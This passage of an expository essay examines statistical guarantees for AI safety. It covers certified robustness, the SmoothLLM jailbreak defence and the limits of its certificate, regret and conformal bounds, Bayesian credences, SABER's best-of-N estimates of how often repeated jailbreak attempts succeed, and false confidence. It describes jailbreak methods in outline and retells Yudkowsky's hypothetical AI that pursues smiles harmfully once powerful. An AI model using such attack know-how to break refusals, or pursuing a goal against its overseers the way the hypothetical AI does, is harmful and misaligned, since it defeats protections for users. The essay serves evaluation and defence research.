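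The result still depends on two searches. First, the attack program searches for the most damaging change to each image. It often misses the worst one, so the certificate covers only what this program finds, and a better program may find more. Second, the tester must search for the worst setting. Trying every setting is slow, so Feng and colleagues use Bayesian optimization, which fits a probabilistic model to the p-values computed so far and next tries a setting where the model's prediction is high or very uncertain. Because this search may miss the worst setting, they require a p-value somewhat below 0.05. How far below depends on how smoothly the p-value varies between settings, which a tester would have to assume. In a check on 100 combinations of settings, the search gave a higher, and so more cautious, p-value than an exhaustive search did.

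The guarantee also covers only changes up to a fixed size, because no classifier could limit the risk from an attacker who could change an image by any amount. And it assumes that the 1,000 images are a random sample of those the classifier will be used on. Within these limits, the method can compare models. Among nine classifiers, larger ones resisted attacks better than smaller ones of the same design. Feng and colleagues also restate their guarantee, "loosely speaking", as a probability above 95% that the risk is below 10%. A statement like that needs a prior, and Ladkin and Littlewood's 19-in-20 chance had the same problem.

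### Certificates for chatbots

Defenders can't add Gaussian noise to text, so they have to replace whole characters instead. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) defends against jailbreaks that add a string of characters to a harmful request. The defence works because these strings are fragile. When 10% of the characters were changed at random, the success rate of one such attack fell below 1% for some kinds of change. SmoothLLM makes N copies of each prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A judge program decides which responses are jailbroken, and the user gets a response that agrees with the majority.

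The certificate gives the probability that this defence works. If a is the chance that one altered copy does not lead to a jailbreak, the probability is

Σ C(N, t) aᵗ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

which is the chance that at least half of the copies are harmless. To calculate a, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack string is "k-unstable": it fails if at least k of its characters change, and works otherwise. The rest is counting. Take a prompt of 240 characters, 100 of which belong to the attack string, and let the defence pick 24 characters to change. If k is 6, about 98% of the copies have enough changes in the right place. With ten copies, the chance that the defence fails is then well below one in a million.

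Cohen and colleagues did not need such an assumption, because they measured the vote on the actual image and derived from it what happens on nearby images. Robey and colleagues assume a property of the attack, and they call this a simplifying assumption.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested that property on two models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, using 500 harmful requests and two kinds of attack. Success rates declined gradually as more characters changed and did not drop to zero at some k. In one experiment, the fitted curve levels off at about 4%, however many characters change. They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. Setting ε to zero recovers the main part of the old assumption.

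The worked example uses the same prompt lengths. For one attack on Llama 2, the measured success rate falls to 5% at six changes, so k = 6 and ε = 0.05. Each copy is therefore harmless with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 0.929. With ten copies, the defence fails at most about 1 time in 48,000.

But k and ε describe the attack, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate them from existing attacks. Their second attack, which relies more on meaning than on exact characters, survives more alteration, so it needs a higher k for the same ε. If attackers move to a technique that still succeeds on 60% of sufficiently altered copies, the guaranteed chance of a harmless copy falls to 39%, and the guarantee for ten copies falls from almost 100% to 34%. Adding copies lowers the guarantee further, to about 2% with a hundred copies, because a majority vote over more copies is more likely to match the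 more probable outcome for a single copy.

The certificate thus again depends on an assumption about the attacker. This assumption is an estimate from past attackers that a new one can falsify, although it does not concern how often each class of attack occurs, as the pᵢ did. The certificate also assumes that attackers do not adapt to the altered copies while the defence runs. Robey and colleagues found that their defence resisted attacks designed with it in mind, but their tests cover only the attacks they tried. Both models in the 2025 study have 7 billion parameters, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra warn that their fitted curves may not hold for other models or attacks. This certificate for chatbots is therefore much weaker than the one Cohen and colleagues gave for images in 2019.

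### Guarantees over a long sequence

Another kind of guarantee drops the defined set of attacks and allows any sequence of events, but it limits only the total number of errors. Suppose a developer has K filters for spotting attacks and doesn't know which is best. The Hedge algorithm starts with equal weights on all of them. For each prompt it picks a filter at random, in proportion to the weights. Afterwards it multiplies every filter's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that filter's loss on the prompt (say 0 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong) and η sets the speed of learning. The difference between the algorithm's total loss and that of the best single filter is its regret. As *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) recounts, Freund and Schapire proved that with a suitable η the expected regret after T prompts is at most

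√((T/2) ln K)

The attacker may know the algorithm and the current weights. The proof needs only that the attacker can't predict the next random pick.

With ten filters and 3,000 prompts, the bound is 59 more mistakes than the best filter makes, an excess of about 2% of the prompts. The bound grows slowly with the number of filters, and a billion of them would raise it only to 176. The number of prompts matters much more. To bring the average regret for ten filters down to 1 in 1,000, the developer needs about 1.15 million prompts. Even then, the guarantee is only relative to the best filter, so if all ten filters miss a new technique, the system can miss it every time and have no regret.

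Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give a guarantee with an absolute target. Recall the filter that reports a set of possible labels for each prompt, using a threshold from 999 labelled examples. It kept its 95% coverage only while new prompts came from the same source as the old ones. Adaptive conformal inference changes the threshold after every prompt. If α is the target error rate and αₜ the rate the method currently aims at, the rule is

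αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the correct label was missing from the set and 0 if it was there, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005. With a target of 5%, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.00475, which makes the next set larger, and each hit raises it by 0.00025. Nineteen hits cancel one miss.

If αₜ falls below zero, the filter reports every possible label. It then can't miss, so αₜ has to rise again. At the other end, an αₜ above 1 gives an empty set, which always misses and so pushes αₜ down. This means that αₜ never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Since the total change in αₜ is γ times the sum of all the differences α − errₜ, that sum can't grow without limit either. For any sequence of prompts, the share of misses after T steps therefore differs from α by at most

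(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

For α₁ = 0.05, this bound is 191/T. After 3,000 prompts the share of misses is at most 11.4%, and after 100,000 it is within 0.2 percentage points of 5%.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, using it to predict a range for each day's volatility with a target coverage of 90%. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, a version with a fixed αₜ fell far short of 90% during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to it. This is good evidence for an attacker whose behavior drifts, even abruptly, but not for one who deliberately tries to defeat the method, since market movements aren't chosen to do that.

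The method also needs the correct label after every prompt. Attackers who get past a filter usually don't report it, so some misses that should lower αₜ would count as hits.

### What an average leaves out

A useless filter can meet the same target without looking at any prompt. If it reports every label for nineteen of every twenty prompts and none for the twentieth, its coverage is exactly 95%. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes an algorithm of this kind, and *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes one among its baselines, with "perfect validity but practically useless set predictions". An attacker who noticed the pattern would wait for every twentieth prompt. Researchers therefore also try to keep the sets small. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret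 Minimization* (2026) makes small sets a second goal alongside coverage, in a setting where the learner gets only partial feedback.

According to *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025), low regret in the ordinary sense does not by itself guarantee the right coverage when an adversary picks the data. The method in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) achieves the target coverage separately for each threshold it uses, even on adversarial data. The alternating filter fails that standard because it is always right with one threshold and never with the other. The 2022 method can also guarantee coverage within groups of inputs, which may overlap, but the user has to list the groups in advance, so an attacker can still look for an unlisted group.

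No refinement of this sort removes the averaging over time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, describes long-run coverage as the best one can generally hope for without assumptions about the data. Over 3,000 prompts, the bound of Gibbs and Candès permits up to 341 misses, and it doesn't restrict when they occur or how much harm each one does. That may be acceptable for a spam filter. If one successful attack could do irreversible damage, the defender needs a limit on the first miss, which a long-run average doesn't provide. The regret bound has the same limitation, because it assumes that the loss in each round is capped and that the game continues after a bad round.

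### The dispute over online learning

These results later became part of an argument about which kind of statistics suits AI safety. *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, argues against the view that Bayesian methods are superior in principle. Steinhardt calls it a "myth" that frequentist methods have to assume a correct model or independent data. His counterexample is a bettor who knows nothing about horses but sees other people's bets before each race. With a regret-minimizing algorithm, the bettor soon does almost as well on average as the best of these people, even if there are a billion of them and an adversary fixes the results.

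Steinhardt also compares what each side assumes. Online learning assumes that at least one predictor on the list makes few errors, and guarantees that the algorithm makes only slightly more. A Bayesian assumes that the data came from the prior, and is guaranteed to do at least as well as any other method if so. Steinhardt objects that it is often hard to tell what a prior implies, and that the data very rarely come from it. Since Bayesian methods often work well anyway, Steinhardt suspects that they rely on some other, much less explicit assumption.

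As Steinhardt points out, Hedge and Bayesian updating can be the same calculation. Suppose each expert assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. With η = 1, Hedge multiplies each expert's weight by that probability, which is Bayes' rule. The regret bound holds whether or not any of the experts is right, so a frequentist can use the calculation without believing in the prior.

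*Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) compares Bayesian learning with regret minimization in a theoretical market where investors learn from random payoffs. A Bayesian who considers a finite set of models that includes the true one learns the truth exponentially fast, and a regret-minimizing investor competing with this Bayesian eventually loses almost all market share. But a Bayesian whose set omits the true model can also be driven out of the market. Regret minimization is therefore safer for an investor who doubts that the set includes the true model, though the payoffs in this market are random rather than chosen to hurt a particular investor.

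One critic of Steinhardt's essay objected that the adversarial results are not statistics, because they concern a game against an opponent who knows the player's strategy. There is no unknown distribution to estimate, and the player randomizes only to make the opponent's knowledge less useful. The critic argued that calling every non-Bayesian method frequentist would make the equations of physics frequentist too. The critic describes the game accurately, but the border between such games and statistics is less clear than the objection implies. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys methods that treat forecasting as a game and produce predictions by correcting past mistakes. A developer who needs a guarantee can use an adversarial result whether it is called statistics or game theory, provided it is clear that the probability in it refers to the developer's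 own random choices.

A more damaging objection is that the choice of predictors relies on hidden assumptions. Someone who wants to assume nothing would have to include every possible sequence of yes-or-no answers to T questions. There are 2ᵀ of these, and the regret bound becomes 0.59T. Tossing a coin would produce only 0.5T errors on average, so the bound is worthless. The guarantee is useful only when the list is much shorter and still contains a good predictor.

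Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, replied in the comments on *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. He argued that Bayesianism is a standard for reasoning, not a set of algorithms, so if a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. He also doubted that online learning could handle a self-improving AI whose real goal is to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it produces smiles by making people happy, so its record contains no errors to learn from. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the universe with tiny smiling faces, and this first error can't be corrected. Yudkowsky's rough alternative was an AI that is uncertain about what its programmers want and asks them when it matters.

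Steinhardt thought an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would also cope with such a change of context, but sketched a solution anyway. The learning algorithm gets an extra action, "query programmer", with a small fixed penalty of, say, 0.001. Asking is the better choice while the AI is noticeably uncertain about its other actions, and it begins to act alone as the uncertainty shrinks. The sketch requires an upper limit on the regret of each untried action. Finding that limit is the whole difficulty in the smile example, and Steinhardt admitted that his sketch left out how to do it.

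Steinhardt also conceded that nothing can be guaranteed without assumptions, since moving a speck of dust might make the universe explode. Even the assumption that a fairly short computer program determines the consequences of the AI's actions is too weak. For every such program, a slightly longer one behaves identically up to the present and then attaches an enormous penalty to the next action. A Bayesian can give the longer program a low prior probability, but in Steinhardt's view this only ignores the problem.

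## Bayesian credences about attacks

A Bayesian gives the unknown risk R a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each value is. The distribution before the tests is called the prior. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior, the distribution after the tests, by multiplying the weight of each value by the probability of the test results under that value, then rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1.

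For the running example, assume again that the testers drew their attacks at random from the mix that real attackers use. A common starting point is the uniform prior, which treats every R from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. A clean record of N tests has probability (1 − R)ᴺ, so the high values of R lose almost all their weight. The credence that R is at most r becomes

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ⁺¹

With N = 3,000, the credence that R is at most 1 in 1,000 rises from 0.1% before the tests to 95.03% after them.

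The uniform prior is the beta distribution Beta(1, 1). In general, Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to Rᵃ⁻¹(1 − R)ᵇ⁻¹ and a mean of a/(a + b). Updating a beta prior adds the number of successful attacks to a and the number of failed ones to b, so 3,000 failed attacks turn the uniform prior into Beta(1, 3001). Its mean is 1/3,002, or about 0.00033, which is also the probability that the next attack succeeds.

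For the reactor software, Littlewood and Wright calculate that 4,602 clean tests give 99% credence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, while the frequentist bound needs 4,603. With N clean tests, the frequentist bound requires 0.999ᴺ to be at most 0.01, and the Bayesian calculation requires the same of 0.999ᴺ⁺¹, so the uniform prior is equivalent to one extra clean test. The difference is still one test when the record includes one failure (6,635 Bayesian, 6,636 frequentist).

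But the frequentist's 99% is the coverage of the procedure, while the Bayesian's 99% is a credence about R itself, given this one record. The Bayesian figure is what most people want to know, and it makes Ladkin and Littlewood's "19-in-20 chance" legitimate, but it depends on the prior. All 1,000 systems in the earlier example were slightly too risky, yet a Bayesian with a uniform prior would be 95% sure that each of the 50 or so that passed was safe.

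A posterior also gives predictions. After N clean tests, the probability that none of the next m attacks will succeed is (N + 1)/(N + 1 + m). For the running example, that is 75% for the next 1,000 attacks and 50% for the next 3,000. Littlewood and Wright would prefer regulators to set requirements in this form, because it concerns what the system will do in use. After 4,602 clean tests, someone can be 99% sure that the system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 and still give an 18% probability to at least one failure in the next 1,000 demands. Frequentists have no equivalent theory of prediction. A common shortcut is to treat the best estimate of the rate as the true rate, but after a clean record that estimate is zero, which implies that no attack will ever succeed.

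### One prior or five

The uniform prior on R does not distinguish between attack classes. Another analyst might give each class its own uniform prior on qᵢ. The expected success rate in a class with nᵢ clean tests is then 1/(nᵢ + 2). This is 0.00067 for class 5, which had 1,500 tests, and 0.125 for class 3, which had six. Weighted by the test profile, the five rates add up to an expected risk of 0.0016, almost five times the first analyst's 0.00033.

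The two analysts' priors disagree strongly about the risk R, though both analysts could say that they assumed nothing. Before the tests, the first gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that R is at most 0.001, and the second gives about 1 in 400 billion. The second probability is so small because that analyst treats R as an average of five separate rates, which can be that low only if nearly all of them are tiny. After the same 3,000 clean tests, the first analyst is 95% sure that R is at most 0.001 and the second is 21% sure.

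Splitting the attacks into more classes would raise the second analyst's expected risk further, although the system and the test record would not change. This is a problem for the idea that a uniform prior represents ignorance. Someone who is ignorant about R and someone who is ignorant about each qᵢ believe different things, and the data cannot be used to decide which kind of ignorance is right.

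### Beliefs about the attackers

Both figures also rely on the test profile as a description of real attacks. A Bayesian who doubts this needs a second prior, for the attack distribution. If beliefs about the attackers are independent of beliefs about the system, the expected risk is the sum over classes of the expected share times the expected success rate. With five uniform priors on the qᵢ, it depends heavily on the shares:

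| Expected mix of attacks | Expected risk |
|---|---|
| Same as the tests | 0.0016 |
| A tenth moves from class 5 to class 3 | 0.014 |
| Equal shares | 0.027 |
| Class 3 only | 0.125 |

More tests of the system would not show which row is right. The probability of the test results does not depend on the pᵢ, so Bayes' rule leaves beliefs about them unchanged. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) therefore uses information about the distribution of inputs separately from the test results and prior assumptions about failure. According to *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013), it is difficult or even impossible to know exactly how people will use a program until it is on the market.

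Logs of real attacks do provide information about the pᵢ. The usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two categories and is also updated by adding the observed counts. Suppose the developer starts with a count of 1 for each class and then logs 100 attacks, none of them from class 3. Class 3 then has an expected share of 1/105, almost five times its share of the tests, and adds 0.0012 to the expected risk. If the developer had started with a count of 0.2 for each class, the expected share would be 0.2/101 and class 3 would add 0.00025.

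*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates the reliability of teams of AI agents from test results and usage logs. It calls a single Dirichlet prior "rarely defensible" when the log is short, and uses a set of priors instead. When an attacker adapts, beliefs about the pᵢ can't be independent of beliefs about the qᵢ, so the simple sum above no longer gives the expected risk.

### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

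Beta distributions also help estimate the risk from attackers who try repeatedly. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method for predicting how many harmful requests an attacker can get answered in 1,000 attempts each when testers can make only 100. This team is different from the one behind PROSAC.

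The model gives each harmful request its own success chance θ, which stays the same from one attempt to the next. Across requests, θ follows a Beta(a, b) distribution. This covers the ground between equal small chances for every request and a few requests that always work. The share of requests that yield at least one success in N independent attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ, which works out as

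S(N) = 1 − Γ(a + b)Γ(b + N) / (Γ(b)Γ(a + b + N)) ≈ 1 − (Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)) N⁻ᵃ

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The share of requests that still resist therefore shrinks in proportion to N⁻ᵃ. If the testers have measured S(n) for a small number of attempts n, they can drop the constant and extrapolate directly:

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) (n/N)ᵃ

For one combination of attack, model and judge, the fitted a was 0.37, so making ten times as many attempts leaves 10⁻⁰·³⁷, or 43%, of the resisting requests unbroken. Of the requests that withstood 100 attempts, 57% can be expected to be broken during the next 900. The simpler method that Feng and colleagues use for comparison takes each request's observed success rate as its true θ, so it predicts that a request with no observed successes will never be broken.

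SABER's formula was tested on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two automated judges. The true rates came from 10,000 attempts per request in each of the twelve combinations. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. The largest error was about 6 points (82.5% predicted, 88.6% measured). The formula can also predict how many attempts an attacker needs to break 95% of the requests. From 200 attempts per request, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

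These are good predictions, but nine of the twelve for 1,000 attempts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety claim. The beta distribution fitted the data well in nine combinations, was borderline in one and failed in two. It also implies that every request eventually breaks. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which some requests are unbreakable, but 100 failed attempts can hardly distinguish an unbreakable request from one that breaks 1 time in 10,000.

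For real attackers, the most important assumption is that attempts are independent. The model treats the thousandth attempt on a request as a fresh draw with the same θ as the first. If an attacker learns from failures, θ rises and the formula underestimates the risk. The fitted values are also specific to one set of requests and one way of attacking, so the method provides a qᵢ for many attempts but not the pᵢ.

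SABER is only partly Bayesian. It sets a and b by maximum likelihood, using the values that make the observed counts most probable, so its "prior" is an estimate of how requests differ and doesn't represent anyone's beliefs. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) give a fuller Bayesian analysis in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, computing a separate beta posterior for every prompt. They sent 100 harmful prompts repeatedly to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which nearly always refused most of them. But the posterior gave a 90% probability that the model refused at least one of the prompts less than 2% of the time, which would let an attacker who found that prompt succeed on almost every try.

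Kher and colleagues' method also lets testers choose each new prompt based on the results so far. Frequentists need tools such as e-values for this. A posterior needs no correction because it depends only on the prior and the results.

### Why use credences at all

Credences can combine different kinds of evidence. *Bayesian Statistics* (2024), a review for reliability engineers, recommends them for systems that are expensive to test or never fail in tests, because engineers can add computer simulations and expert opinion to the test results. Suppose an engineer has studied the filter and thinks there is a 50% chance that it blocks class 3 completely, so that q₃ = 0. If it doesn't, any q₃ is equally plausible. Six clean tests were certain in the first case and had an average probability of 1/7 in the second, so the credence in a complete block rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/7), or 87.5%. The expected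 success rate falls from 0.125 to 0.016. The frequentist bound stays at 0.39 because it doesn't use the engineer's opinion.

Assessors can also account for doubt about whether the tests were independent and still derive a conservative bound from a record with no failures, as Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*.

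Another reason to use credences is that they help with decisions. Bishop and colleagues point out that a safety case for a whole plant needs the probability that a subsystem fails on a randomly chosen demand. The mean of the expert's distribution gives this probability, but a confidence bound doesn't. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) also combines a posterior for a model's errors with the costs of failure to judge whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard in British safety law.

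Suppose the developer in the running example expects 100,000 attacks a year, and each success does £1,000 of harm. A new filter would halve the success rate and cost £50,000 a year. With one uniform prior, the expected harm is about £33,000 a year, so the filter isn't worth buying. With five uniform priors, the expected harm is about £158,000, and the filter is worth buying because it would prevent about £79,000 of it. The decision therefore depends on the choice of prior.

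Credences also apply to events that happen only once, such as the next attack on a particular system. Metzger, in *What Do Bayesians Guarantee?*, objects to the common claim that only frequentists offer guarantees. The Bayesian guarantee is consistency, which philosophers usually defend with a "Dutch book" argument. Suppose an analyst considers 10p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the next attack succeeds, and 80p a fair price for one that pays £1 if it fails. Someone can buy both tickets from the analyst for 90p and collect £1 whatever happens, so the analyst is certain to lose 10p. Prices can avoid a certain loss of this kind only if they obey the rules of probability.

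Consistent credences can still be badly mistaken. Metzger favours "objective" Bayesianism, which adds two rules. Credences should match known frequencies, and should otherwise be spread evenly over the basic alternatives. The first rule is sensible but offers little guidance about a new kind of attacker. The second requires the analyst to specify the basic alternatives, and the choice between one prior and five changed the expected risk almost fivefold.

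### How much the prior matters

A practical reply to this objection is to try several priors and see whether the answer changes. The table shows the expected success rate in a class after clean tests under each prior. Beta(½, ½), the Jeffreys prior, is another standard choice for someone who claims no knowledge. Beta(1, 99) represents an optimist who expects 1 attack in 100 to succeed.

| Prior | Class 5 (1,500 tests) | Class 3 (6 tests) | Untested class |
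|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.00067 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Beta(½, ½) | 0.00033 | 0.071 | 0.5 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.00063 | 0.0094 | 0.01 |

The credences from the three priors differ by a factor of two for class 5 and a factor of 13 for class 3. For an untested class, the credence depends entirely on the prior. Comparing the results under different priors shows for which classes the tests have settled the question. But the comparison doesn't determine which prior to use for class 3, and an adaptive attacker will prefer the classes where the credence depends on the prior.

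Hierarchical models let the data determine part of the prior. They assume that the classes are related, for example that all the qᵢ come from one beta distribution, and estimate that distribution from all the classes together. Low success rates in the well-tested classes then lower the estimate for class 3. This is reasonable if class 3 is a variation on a familiar technique. If it works in a different way, the good results elsewhere are irrelevant, and the model makes the defender more confident about a class where the system may be weak.

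Hierarchical models can also make claims more cautious. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, note that testers often build attack prompts as variations on a known weakness, so many are near-duplicates. Their model groups prompts with similar meanings, gives each group a single success rate, and treats the number of groups as unknown. They tested it on four sets of attacks against two small language models. It predicted held-out results better than the usual methods, which overstated the number of independent tests by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The results changed noticeably only under strongly informative priors.

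If the largest of these factors applied to the running example, the 3,000 attacks would count as only 536 independent ones. With a uniform prior, the credence that R is at most 1 in 1,000 would fall from 95% to 42%. The assumption of independence can therefore matter much more than the choice between standard priors.

### Coverage and calibration

Frequentists object that a 95% credence comes with no promise about how often such statements are true. With plenty of data and a uniform prior, the shortfall is negligible: for 3,000 tests, the Bayesian's upper limit on R has a coverage of at least 94.99%. With the six tests of class 3, the upper limit after a clean record is 0.35 and coverage can fall to 92.3%. With the optimist's prior, it can vanish. If q₃ is really 0.2, the optimist's 95% limit is below 0.2 even when all six attacks succeed, so it is wrong every time. (False confidence, a method's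 tendency to give high belief to a claim that is false, is a more general form of this problem.)

Bayesians can reply that they can measure coverage too. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true success rates. The usual method treats the average score as approximately normally distributed, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. After a clean record like the one in the running example, its interval runs from 0 to 0. Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to their stated coverage even with very few questions. When the questions came in related groups, a Bayesian model of the groups was the only method that achieved the right coverage at every sample size.

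The main comparison favours the Bayesian intervals because the simulation drew the true success rates from the same prior that the analysis used, which makes their average coverage correct by construction. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also drew the true rates from other distributions, such as one for models expected to do badly, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the CLT ones. For a single success rate with independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues also recommend the Wilson interval, a frequentist method from 1927 that worked about as well. The evidence has had some effect on frequentists. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) still presents a frequentist toolkit, but acknowledges that one of its own recommended intervals counts in favour of Bayesian methods.

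Analysts can also test their credences by recording them across many systems and comparing them with what happens. If the analysts are calibrated, about 95% of the statements they were 95% sure of will turn out true. This works for the qᵢ, because further tests or later use can show whether a statement was true. It is harder for the pᵢ, because analysts who predicted past attackers well may not predict new ones well. A forecaster who had predicted Japan's monthly breach reports well from April to September 2026 would probably have given very little credence to October's fivefold jump.

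## When a posterior is confidently wrong about safety

The optimist's credences about class 3 were wrong because the prior assumed too much. A flat prior, which seems to assume nothing, can produce credences that are just as wrong. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, which presents the best-known case, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) trace the error to the rules of probability and conclude that a degree of belief based on data should not always be a probability.

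### Satellites and poor tracking data

When a satellite is about to pass close to another satellite or a piece of debris, its operator has to decide whether to move it. Tracking stations measure both orbits with some error, and software projects them forward to the moment of closest approach. The problem then reduces to a plane, and the objects collide if their true displacement in that plane is shorter than their combined radius R. (In this section's satellite examples, R is a radius, not a risk.) The operator has only an estimate of the displacement, with length D. Suppose the estimate's error is normally distributed with the same standard deviation S in both directions.

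With a flat (uniform) prior for the displacement, the posterior is a normal distribution centred on the estimate. The collision probability is the part of it that falls inside a circle of radius R around zero. When S is much larger than R, this is approximately

(R²/2S²) e^(−D²/2S²)

More noise raises the exponential factor, because an estimate that points to a miss becomes weaker evidence of one. But more noise also lowers R²/2S², because the posterior spreads over a larger area and leaves less for the small circle. Once S exceeds about 0.7D, the spreading wins and the collision probability falls. For an estimated distance of five times the combined radius, Balch and colleagues give these figures:

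| Position uncertainty (S/R) | Computed collision probability |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.21% |
| 3.5 | 1.47% |
| 20 | 0.12% |
| 160 | 0.002% |

Aerospace engineers use the term "probability dilution" for this fall in the calculated probability of a collision as tracking becomes less precise. Taken at face value, it means that an operator could make a satellite safer by using a worse radar.

The computed collision probability is highest when the estimate points to a head-on collision (D = 0). If the uncertainty is ten times the satellites' combined size, even this maximum is only 0.5%. Whatever the data, the analyst will therefore be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Ratios above ten are normal, since satellites are metres across and the uncertainties are usually hundreds of metres.

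Operators know that these probabilities are small, so they set low thresholds for action. Balch and colleagues examine one that NASA's collision-avoidance team used in 2014, which classed any probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Suppose two satellites are on course for a head-on collision. D then differs from zero only because of tracking errors, and the exponential factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. At a ratio of ten, the maximum probability is 0.005, so the computed probability exceeds the threshold when the factor is above 0.00044/0.005, or 0.088, and the team flags 91.2% of such collisions. At a ratio of twenty, the maximum is 0.00125 and the team flags 64.8%. Above a ratio of about 34, even the maximum is below the threshold, so the team never flags a collision. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, that happens whenever the uncertainty is more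 than about 170 metres.

A lower threshold helps, but the threshold is not the chance of missing a collision. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, simulated 10,000 predictions for a direct hit at a ratio of ten. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the operator would have dismissed 2% of them, which is 200 times the threshold.

The formula would be right if the orbits themselves were random. If a faulty thruster pushes a satellite in a random direction, a predicted collision does become less likely, and a stronger push reduces the probability further. Measurement noise doesn't change the orbits, but the calculation treats this epistemic uncertainty as if it were aleatory.

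### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond satellites. Their theorem covers any method that turns data into a probability distribution over a continuous unknown, as long as the distribution has a density with a finite peak. For any true value θ, any α between 0 and 1, and any p between 0 and 1, there is a false claim to which the method gives a probability of at least 1 − α in at least a fraction p of repeated draws of the data.

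The proof uses the height of the density's peak, which depends on the data. Choose a height η that the peak stays below in at least a share p of repetitions, and draw a region B of size α/η around θ. Whenever the peak is below η, the probability of B is at most its size times η, which is α. The claim that θ lies outside B then has a probability of at least 1 − α, but it is false because B contains θ.

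In the running example of 3,000 attacks, a uniform prior on the risk gives a posterior density that never exceeds 3,001, however many attacks succeed. Suppose the true risk is 0.0005. The interval from 0.000492 to 0.000508 contains it, but is only 0.000016 wide, so its posterior probability is at most 3,001 × 0.000016, or 4.8%. The Bayesian will therefore always be more than 95% sure, wrongly, that the risk lies outside this interval.

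No regulator would ask about that interval. According to *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (2023), most statisticians have dismissed the theorem, apparently because they doubt that it affects any claim of interest. Balch and colleagues admit that nobody would deliberately look for claims like the one in their proof, but they answer that engineers can't choose their claims. The operator has to ask whether the satellites will collide, and the collision circle is tiny compared with the uncertainty.

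Ryan Martin's *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) gives an example that does not involve a tiny region. Ten measurements come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is 10. The analyst uses a prior that other statisticians designed for estimating this ratio. In 1,000 simulated data sets, the posterior probability of the false claim that the ratio is at most 9 was often close to 1.

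Whether a claim suffers from false confidence seems to depend more on the shape of the region it describes than on the region's size. In *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, Martin (2024) proves that, for normally distributed estimates with a flat prior, false confidence affects claims that the truth lies outside a convex region (one with no dents or holes) when the truth is on the region's edge. "The satellites are further apart than R" is such a claim. If the true distance equals S, for instance, the posterior probability that it is greater than S is always above 60%. Random errors make the estimated distance too long on average, and the posterior then spreads further outwards from that estimate. Claims that a weighted sum of the unknowns is above or below some value don't have this problem. Martin suspects that all other claims are affected at least mildly,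 but hasn't proved it.

### Beliefs that need not add up to one

The probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must sum to 1, so whatever the analyst doesn't assign to the first goes to the second. With poor data it makes sense to have little belief in a collision, but the addition rule then forces a strong belief in safety. Balch and colleagues therefore want beliefs that can be low for both a claim and its opposite. They call such beliefs non-additive. The plausibility of a claim is 1 minus the belief in its opposite, so a collision can be highly plausible even if no evidence supports it.

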